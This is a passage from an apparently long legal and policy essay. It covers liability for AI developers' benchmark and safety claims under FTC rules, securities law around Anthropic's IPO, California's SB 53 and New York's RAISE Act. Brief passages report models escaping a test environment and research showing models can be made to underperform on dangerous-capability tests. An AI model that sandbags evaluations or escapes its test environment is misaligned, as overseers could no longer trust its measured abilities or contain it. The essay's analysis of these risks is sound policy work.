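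ICLE is probably right that nobody could reasonably expect a chatbot to always be correct. But if a company deliberately steers its chatbot's answers in its own favor, a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that.

ICLE also found no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and the FTC Act. A policy statement has no legal force of its own, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

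Both sets of critics accept that the FTC can act against false factual claims in marketing. The advocacy groups cite the Workado, DoNotPay and IntelliVision cases as proper uses of that power. Dropping the proposal would not reduce the legal risk for a developer that advertised a false benchmark score.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic filed its registration statement, a Form S-1, on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

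The sale exposed the company to section 11 of the Securities Act. If the registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, buyers can sue without proving that anyone lied or was careless, and normally without proving that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

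Section 11 also covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5 does not. A registration statement is defective if it leaves out a material fact that SEC rules require, and those rules require the company to describe the main risks of the investment. A developer whose tests had found a problem serious enough to threaten its business could not avoid liability by saying nothing about testing.

Buyers can recover only what they lost, measured from a price no higher than the offering price. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, so someone who paid the $83 offering price had no loss to claim. If the price had fallen to $60 when investors sued, they could claim at most $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if every share in the offering qualified. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology stocks, caused part of the drop. In a Rule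 10b-5 case, the investors would have to separate the causes themselves.

These claims become harder to bring over time. Buyers on the stock exchange can sue only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement, a requirement that the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Once employees and early investors sell shares that the statement did not cover, most new buyers cannot tell whether it covered theirs.

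### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", which an investor would struggle to prove false. The cover also makes a checkable statement about safety governance, that directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, will make up a majority of the board. It carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, so the SEC's review would be no defense.

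Most press coverage of Anthropic's IPO filing was about its warnings. The risk section takes up 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing also lists extra safety testing as a risk to the company's competitive position.

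Such warnings could help Anthropic defend its forecasts, but only under the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, because the statutory safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing discloses the FTC inquiry and that some models had already escaped a test environment. If the filing had said only that models "could" escape, it would have given investors a half-truth.

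In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, thinks the filing still plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, as an ordinary technical matter. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. An investor could hardly sue over the filing's tone, particularly since it includes an extinction warning. A commitment to admit outside evaluators is different, because anyone can check whether Anthropic admitted them.

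*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, so its more lenient treatment of sincere opinions would apply to a statement in the filing such as "we believe our safeguards are effective".

Test scores can affect what investors pay for shares without appearing in a registration statement. Before the offering, PitchBook gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a score like that were wrong and appeared only in a launch announcement, section 11 would not apply, and investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter. The stock market listing has made reliance easier to show, because shareholders who never read the announcement may now be able to argue that they relied on it through the share price, which private investors could not do.

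### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law aimed directly at what frontier developers say about safety. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful of firms have done. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework (the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk) and summarizing their risk assessments in a report with each new model.

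The law bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Larger developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk here means only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model, for example, helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

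The law therefore covers a claim that a model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, but not an inflated programming score, even though both may appear in the same document.

The exception covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A safety manager who sincerely repeats a result from an obviously broken test meets only the first condition. This standard is close to that of the English Misrepresentation Act, under which a speaker must have had reasonable grounds, and is much stricter on companies than the law of fraud.

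Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53, and only the larger companies face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone will not deter such a company, but a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk might, especially if shareholders could quote it.

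New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version. The legislature had passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also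 work independently for long periods, admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had complied with the law. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

The ambiguity matters because a company writes its own framework, and drafting a rule loosely makes it easier to argue that its reading was reasonable. A regulator could answer that the public was entitled to read the rule as written, much as the FTC holds an advertiser to every reasonable interpretation of a claim. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies.

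### When outside reviewers disagree

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It also recommended that Anthropic use a larger sample and better questions in its internal surveys of model use.

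A company can violate the FTC's substantiation rule just by making a claim on thin evidence. But SB 53 bans only false or misleading statements, so a correct conclusion with thin published support is probably lawful under it. A lawyer could still argue that the report misled readers by implying that its evidence was enough. Anthropic could answer that it had published the evidence, which allowed METR to criticize it.

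A second dispute concerns a claim that is harder to support. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic concluded in April that its Mythos Preview model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have caught a model with consistent harmful aims, and the dispute is about how reliable that assessment was. Like IntelliVision's "zero" bias, this is a claim of complete absence, which a test cannot establish. "We looked for such propensities in these ways and found none" would be easier to defend, though a regulator would have to read the whole report before calling the stronger version misleading.

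### Benchmark disputes without lawsuits

Public disputes over benchmark scores have mostly been about differences between the model tested and the model available to customers.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the version OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. OpenAI had used a stronger configuration with more computing time, and the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its questions, which many of the contributing mathematicians had not known.

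In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, which it labeled experimental. The version it released to the public later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as the site expected, and the site changed its rules. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

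Two months earlier, an OpenAI employee had accused xAI of leaving OpenAI's best result out of a chart that showed Grok 3 in the lead. The missing score came from giving the model 64 attempts at each question and taking its most common answer. xAI replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

None of these disputes appears to have led to a lawsuit or a regulator's case, though the legal theories exist. A customer who paid for o3 because of the 25% figure could argue, as Waste Management did about SAP's demonstration, that the seller showed one product and delivered another. But that customer would have to show a loss from buying a model that was worse at research mathematics than expected. Llama 4 was free to download, so most of its users paid Meta nothing. A competitor would not need to be a customer, but it would have to prove that it lost business because of the chart,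 at a time when a new model could reverse the ranking within weeks.

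## What the cases would demand of an evaluation report, and whether liability would improve it

No court has ruled on the disputed benchmark scores of o3, Llama 4 or Grok 3, so predicting how a judge would treat such scores means reasoning from cases about other claims. The table below compares the main cases. For those that settled, the second column gives what the claimant would have had to prove.

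| Who made the claim, and what it was | Who had to prove what | Did state of mind matter? | Outcome | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS: a system live in nine months | The buyer: nobody had properly analyzed the timetable, and the bid leader knew it | Yes | Judgment for the buyer, then a settlement | £318 million |
| NetSuite: what its retail software did | The buyer: NetSuite knowingly made false statements that led it to sign | Yes | Verdict for the seller, overturned on appeal | None at that stage |
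| Quaker State: tests prove its oil protects better | A competitor: the tests did not prove it | No | Commercial banned | None at that stage |
| POM Wonderful: its juice treats disease | The FTC: POM lacked the evidence experts require | No | Order upheld but eased | None |
| Workado: 98.3% accuracy | The FTC: the figure was false or unsupported | No | Consent order | None |
| IntelliVision: zero bias | The FTC: the claim was false or unsupported | No | Consent order | None |
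| Pieces: severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 | Texas: the figure was deceptive | Not decided | Promise to disclose methods or hire an auditor | None |
| DoNotPay: a "robot lawyer" | The FTC: the promise was false or unsupported | No | Consent order | $193,000 |
| Air AI: software that does an agent's "entire job" | The FTC: false or unsupported claims, and broken sales rules | No | Proposed order | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
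| Microsoft: users say Copilot makes them productive | Microsoft: it had objective support | No | Advertising industry body recommended changes | None |
| Apple: a more capable Siri | Buyers: the advertising made them overpay | Not decided | Class settlement, awaiting final approval | $250 million |
| GigaCloud: "complex AI software" | Investors: the claim was false and executives knew | Yes | Proposed settlement | $2.75 million |
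| Movado: a working physiotherapy app | An investor: the app did not work, and the founders knew or did not care | Yes | Judgment for the investor | His loss was $250,000 |
| Tesla, to investors: "capable of zero intervention drives" | Investors: the claim was false and Musk knew | Yes | Dismissed | None |
| Tesla, to car buyers: "Full Self-Driving Capability" | California's DMV: the name misled, and Tesla should have known | Carelessness was enough | Violation found; Tesla changed its marketing | None |
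| Tesla, to drivers: the name "Autopilot" | Crash victims: a defect helped cause the crash | For punitive damages | Verdict, which Tesla is contesting | $243 million, if it stands |

The amounts companies paid had little to do with how wrong their claims were. Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing, although the FTC alleged that their tests did not support their figures. Apple agreed to pay $250 million over features that were mostly late. Large payments went to claimants with a huge loss, such as Sky, or to many buyers with small losses. A developer that overstates a benchmark score will often face neither kind of claimant.

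The Ninth Circuit's *Grouse River Outfitters, Ltd. v. Oracle Corporation* (2021) set aside the NetSuite verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly dismissed two of NetSuite's statements as puffery. One was "Speed of deployment in months not years". The court reasoned that a deployment meets that claim only if it takes under 12 months. The other was that subscribers would never need to back up, upgrade or replace their software, which the court called sweeping but specific. The court also revived a claim under a California law on stolen property that lets victims recover three times their loss, although the state's appeal courts were then divided over whether that law covers ordinary commercial fraud. The ruling sets no precedent, but a seller would be unwise to assume that a broad, confident claim will count as puffery.

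### An announcement in five sentences

Suppose the invoice company launches an AI assistant for accountants with this announcement:

> This is our most capable model yet. It scores 91% on a benchmark of 500 accounting tasks. It outperforms human experts. It hallucinates in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. Next year it will run whole projects.

"Our most capable model yet" is the safest claim. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, an appeals court treated a modem maker's star ratings against earlier models and a promise to "deliver the fastest speeds" as puffery. But the FTC reads an advertisement as a whole. If a company prints the claim above a table in which last year's model does better on tax questions, readers may take it as a summary of the table. The company should keep both models' results on the same tests, including those on which the new model does worse.

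"Outperforms human experts" is the riskiest claim. The FTC would ask for the comparison, as it did with DoNotPay. Readers will also take the 91% score in the previous sentence as proof, so under the *Castrol* rule a competitor need only show that the benchmark never compared the model with anyone. An accounting firm that lost clients to the assistant might try to sue on the same ground. Shareholders would have a harder case, because they would have to make the comparison themselves, which Cruise's investors failed to do.

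To support a comparison with experts, the company should record who the experts were, what tools and time they had, and how graders judged the work without knowing who had done it. The comparison also needs many tasks, as DoNotPay's comparison with lawyers would, because a five-point lead on 200 tasks could be chance.

The FTC, a state attorney general or a customer whose contract repeats the hallucination rate could challenge it. To support "fewer than 1 in 1,000", the company would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no hallucination. It should keep its definition, the graders' instructions and a count of the questions the assistant refused to answer. A notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" would not help much, because it doesn't tell customers how often the assistant makes them. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law and AI, says it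 is unclear whether such notices shield companies from liability at all.

The legal risk of saying "next year it will run whole projects" depends on the audience. A listed company that adds specific warnings is fairly safe from its shareholders. The risk from customers is greater, at least in England, where EDS lost because it had falsely assured Sky that it had properly analyzed the time it needed. A customer suing over the forecast would have difficulty with the word "projects", which could mean anything from a set of expense claims to a year's audit. Defining the word would make the forecast more useful to customers and easier to sue over. Before the launch, the company should record why it chose that date, what progress it expected and which of its engineers disagreed. Fleischaker similarly advises collecting evidence at the time of a claim, and notes that phrases such as "in development"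 may carry less risk than the present tense.

### When a true score misleads

Suppose that 100 of the 500 tasks behind the 91% score were in the model's training data, and that it got all 100 right. It therefore solved 355 of the other 400, or 89%. The company has published a true score, but 89% is the better guide to how the assistant will handle a new client's accounts.

Some real models have seen far more of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied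 a typing error. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its rank among the four models fell from first to last.

A plaintiff who relies on the lower figure may understate the model's ability. In the accounting example, the same method would give 355 out of 500, or 71%, for a model that solves 89% of unfamiliar tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. But ERNIE had reproduced 80% of the questions, so a score of 17% means that it solved about 86% of the rest. The leak may have added only a few points, but nobody can be sure, because the questions that ERNIE did not reproduce word for word may also have been in its training data. This uncertainty would probably be enough for the FTC, because a company that can't separate its model's memory from its ability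 lacks good evidence for a claim about ability, whichever figure is right.

A small amount of contamination may do little harm. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied small models trained on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

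Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran a comparison between 89 familiar programming tasks and versions that other researchers had slightly altered. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 84% on the originals and 68% on the altered versions. The altered tasks may have been harder, which would explain part of the drop. In another of the paper's experiments, researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach. It gave the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although its instructions included no ranges. This is weaker evidence than ERNIE's copied typing error, because a model that knows choral music could guess the usual ranges.

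A clean test can still measure the wrong thing, as Quaker State's oil flow tests did. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it. If the 500 accounting tasks are multiple-choice questions about tax rules, the score is poor evidence that the assistant can deal with a client with missing receipts.

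Some of the questions may also be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of them. Some had wrong answer keys, and others rejected correct solutions. The true share may be lower, since only eight of the 11 findings the researchers checked by hand were fully confirmed. These flaws can make models look less capable than they are, as well as more capable. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks from two well-known programming benchmarks, average performance rose by nearly 10%. The rankings also changed, so a claim that a model is "the best" may be less reliable than the score it is based on.

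*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that developers have little reason to abandon a benchmark that flatters them. It cites an analysis that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. OpenAI publicly explained why it had stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations. If a company privately lost faith in a benchmark but kept advertising its score, its internal messages would give plaintiffs the proof of knowledge they usually lack.

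Courts would find selective reporting the most familiar flaw, because POM Wonderful advertised one small study of arterial plaque and left out two larger ones. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively and that outsiders have reported lower scores. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. A company can also mislead by leaving out the margin of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers that compare AI systems by having a language model grade them. Fewer than half of the papers for which uncertainty was relevant reported any, and the improvements the papers announced were often smaller than their tests could detect.

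### Do evaluation claims affect decisions?

The threat of liability would make evaluation reports more reliable only if evaluation claims affect decisions, the law can reach those claims, companies lose more from overclaiming than they gain, and they respond by publishing better evidence.

Developers act as if benchmark scores matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The EU's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

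The evidence about customers mostly concerns the word "AI" rather than test results. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that surveyed buyers value a product more if its label mentions AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a label raised people's expectations of a system but not their performance with it. Nisli (2026) argues that a startup's valuation rises as the startup exaggerates its AI. None of this shows that a reader of an evaluation report would pay more for a system that scored 91% than for one that scored 89%.

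The premise is strongest where customers cannot check a claim themselves, as with Workado's detector or Pieces' summaries. A bank choosing a programming model can run its own trial, and may lose only a few days to a misleading score. Liability would therefore help students, patients and small businesses most, though they are also the least likely to sue.

### Can the law reach them?

The obvious way for companies to avoid liability is to be vague. If "91%" can lead to a lawsuit and "our smartest model" cannot, lawyers will recommend the second. Some of this would be an improvement, since customers lose nothing when a company stops claiming "zero bias" without evidence. But when companies replace numbers with adjectives, outsiders lose claims they could test and correct.

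Two things limit how far companies can retreat from specific claims. Buyers who compare products ask for numbers, and a company that won't provide them may lose sales to one that will. Regulators can also look past careful wording. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC would enforce AI companies' safety promises as an ordinary consumer would understand them, even where the language leaves "wiggle room". It concedes that most of the FTC's similar cases about privacy policies ended in settlements, so courts have rarely tested the approach.

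Contract terms are a bigger obstacle, though only for customers. A business that agrees to a non-reliance clause and a liability cap of one year's fees has little to gain by suing over a benchmark score unless it can prove fraud.

Legal scholars questioned whether the FTC would use its powers. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (August 2024), a paper on AI products that claim to do the impossible, considered the FTC well suited to policing them but warned that it was no "silver bullet". The paper found no example of the FTC acting over a false claim about what a product could do. The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 and has since brought others. None of these cases concerned a benchmark score for a general-purpose model.

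### Does overclaiming cost more than it earns?

A company that exaggerates gains only the difference between what it earns and what an honest claim would have earned. Call that gain *G*. If the exaggeration has a probability *p* of leading to a loss *L*, the law deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 subscribers at $49 a month, and half of them would not have signed up without a false accuracy figure. The vendor earns $294,000 a year from that figure. If the chance of a case is 5%, the vendor would have to lose more than about $5.9 million in that case for a year of exaggeration to be unprofitable on average. Workado paid nothing in its case. As *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) notes, the FTC can fine a company for breaking a settlement but not for the original deception, so fines discourage a second false claim much more than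 a first.

Private suits do not fill the gap. *Sow the wind reap the whirlwind*, by the law firm CMS, puts the reported legal costs of the *BSkyB* case at about £70 million, for a contract worth £48 million. Few customers have losses large enough to justify such an expensive case, and those that do usually settle.

The calculation is different for a developer with public shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and the price falls by $10 when it admits that a score was wrong, so investors lose $1 billion. If the company would settle for a tenth of that, and the chance of a suit getting that far is 5%, the expected cost is $5 million. That might outweigh the profit from a few extra points on a benchmark, but it would not outweigh the profit from winning a market. Executives also have personal reasons for caution, since the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that named POM's former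 president personally, although he did not have the final say over its advertisements.

Settlements also leave hard questions open, because they give other companies no reasoning to follow. Lawyers will tell clients not to test on the wrong kind of text, as Workado allegedly did, but no case has established how much contamination makes a score unreliable. The FTC could resolve that by litigating one benchmark dispute to a reasoned decision. It won't get such a decision from cheap cases against companies that cannot afford to defend themselves. Even if the FTC lost, developers would at least know the legal standard.

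### Would companies publish better evidence?

A developer can also respond by publishing less. American law imposes no general duty to publish benchmark scores, and staying silent is safer than telling a half-truth. A 200-page system card gives plaintiffs far more statements to search for mistakes than a rival's slogan does. The strongest objection to liability is therefore that careful developers would carry most of the risk.

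The judges in the POM case similarly worried that under the two-trial rule consumers "may be denied useful, truthful information" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards for frontier models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that by some analyses the quality of reporting has already declined. Liability can hardly be the main cause, since no court has yet held a developer liable for a system card, but it could make the decline worse.

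Companies might also respond to more liability by disclosing more without improving their evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) summarizes research by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but most gave no detailed plan for dealing with them.

Most of the law described here punishes companies for making a product look better than it is, but on a test of hacking or bioweapons knowledge a developer may want a low score. A customer whose model turns out to be more capable than advertised has usually lost nothing, and a competitor would struggle to show lost sales. Testers can easily get a low score by stopping early or using a weak version of the model. Eriksson and colleagues also mention research showing that developers can program a model to underperform.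 In the audit by Wang and colleagues, safety and alignment benchmarks had the largest share of tasks with major flaws, 42%.

California's SB 53 and its New York counterpart are meant to cover this gap, at least for catastrophic risks, but their penalties are small for the largest developers. A stricter approach would borrow the FTC's substantiation rule. A developer that said its model could not help build a weapon would need evidence that its test would have found the ability if the model had it. It would have to record how long the testers tried, what tools they gave the model and whether the model's safeguards were on.

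### Safe harbors and outside audits

Liability might lead companies to publish less, and the best answer is to protect those that publish properly. A safe harbor for evaluation reports could shield a developer from damages, though not from an order to correct the report, if the developer disclosed its test settings, every benchmark it ran, its checks for contamination and the margin of error. Slogans would get no such protection, so publishing a detailed system card would carry less legal risk than publishing a slogan.

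American law already contains parts of this idea. New York's federal courts protect some scientific conclusions if the authors describe their data and methods accurately. The FTC's proposal on steered AI answers has an exception for clear disclosure, which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) calls a "safe harbor". Scholars disagree about how much disclosure can achieve alone. The Regulatory Review reports that Chen Wang, a Berkeley legal scholar, prefers transparency and targeted enforcement to broad new duties, which could slow innovation. She was criticizing an SEC proposal about financial firms' conflicts of interest, but her argument applies here too. Ilan Strauss and colleagues want more, including mandatory reports of AI incidents and active enforcement against AI washing. A safe harbor would suit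 Wang's approach, but it would need the active enforcement Strauss and colleagues want, because companies have no reason to seek protection if nobody sues.

An outside audit could catch problems a developer prefers not to look for. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends third-party audits as a check on selective disclosure and on "safetywashing", in which a company reports measures that make it look safe without making it safer. But auditors also make mistakes, and *Auditing the Audit* (2026) identifies five ways a benchmark audit can go wrong without anyone noticing. The researchers made one of these errors while repairing their own audit. They ask auditors to publish a history of the errors they found and fixed, because a clean result looks the same whether or not the audit worked. A court should therefore be wary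 of treating an auditor's signature as a complete defense.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose official lists of benchmarks that are no longer reliable for a given purpose, which a court could use more easily. In their example, the EU's AI Office would publish the list, explain each decision and tell companies how to interpret old scores. A safe harbor could then exclude any score from a listed benchmark, so a judge would not have to decide whether the questions had leaked. Their plan includes an appeals process, which it would need because the top-ranked company on a benchmark will rarely agree that it is unreliable.
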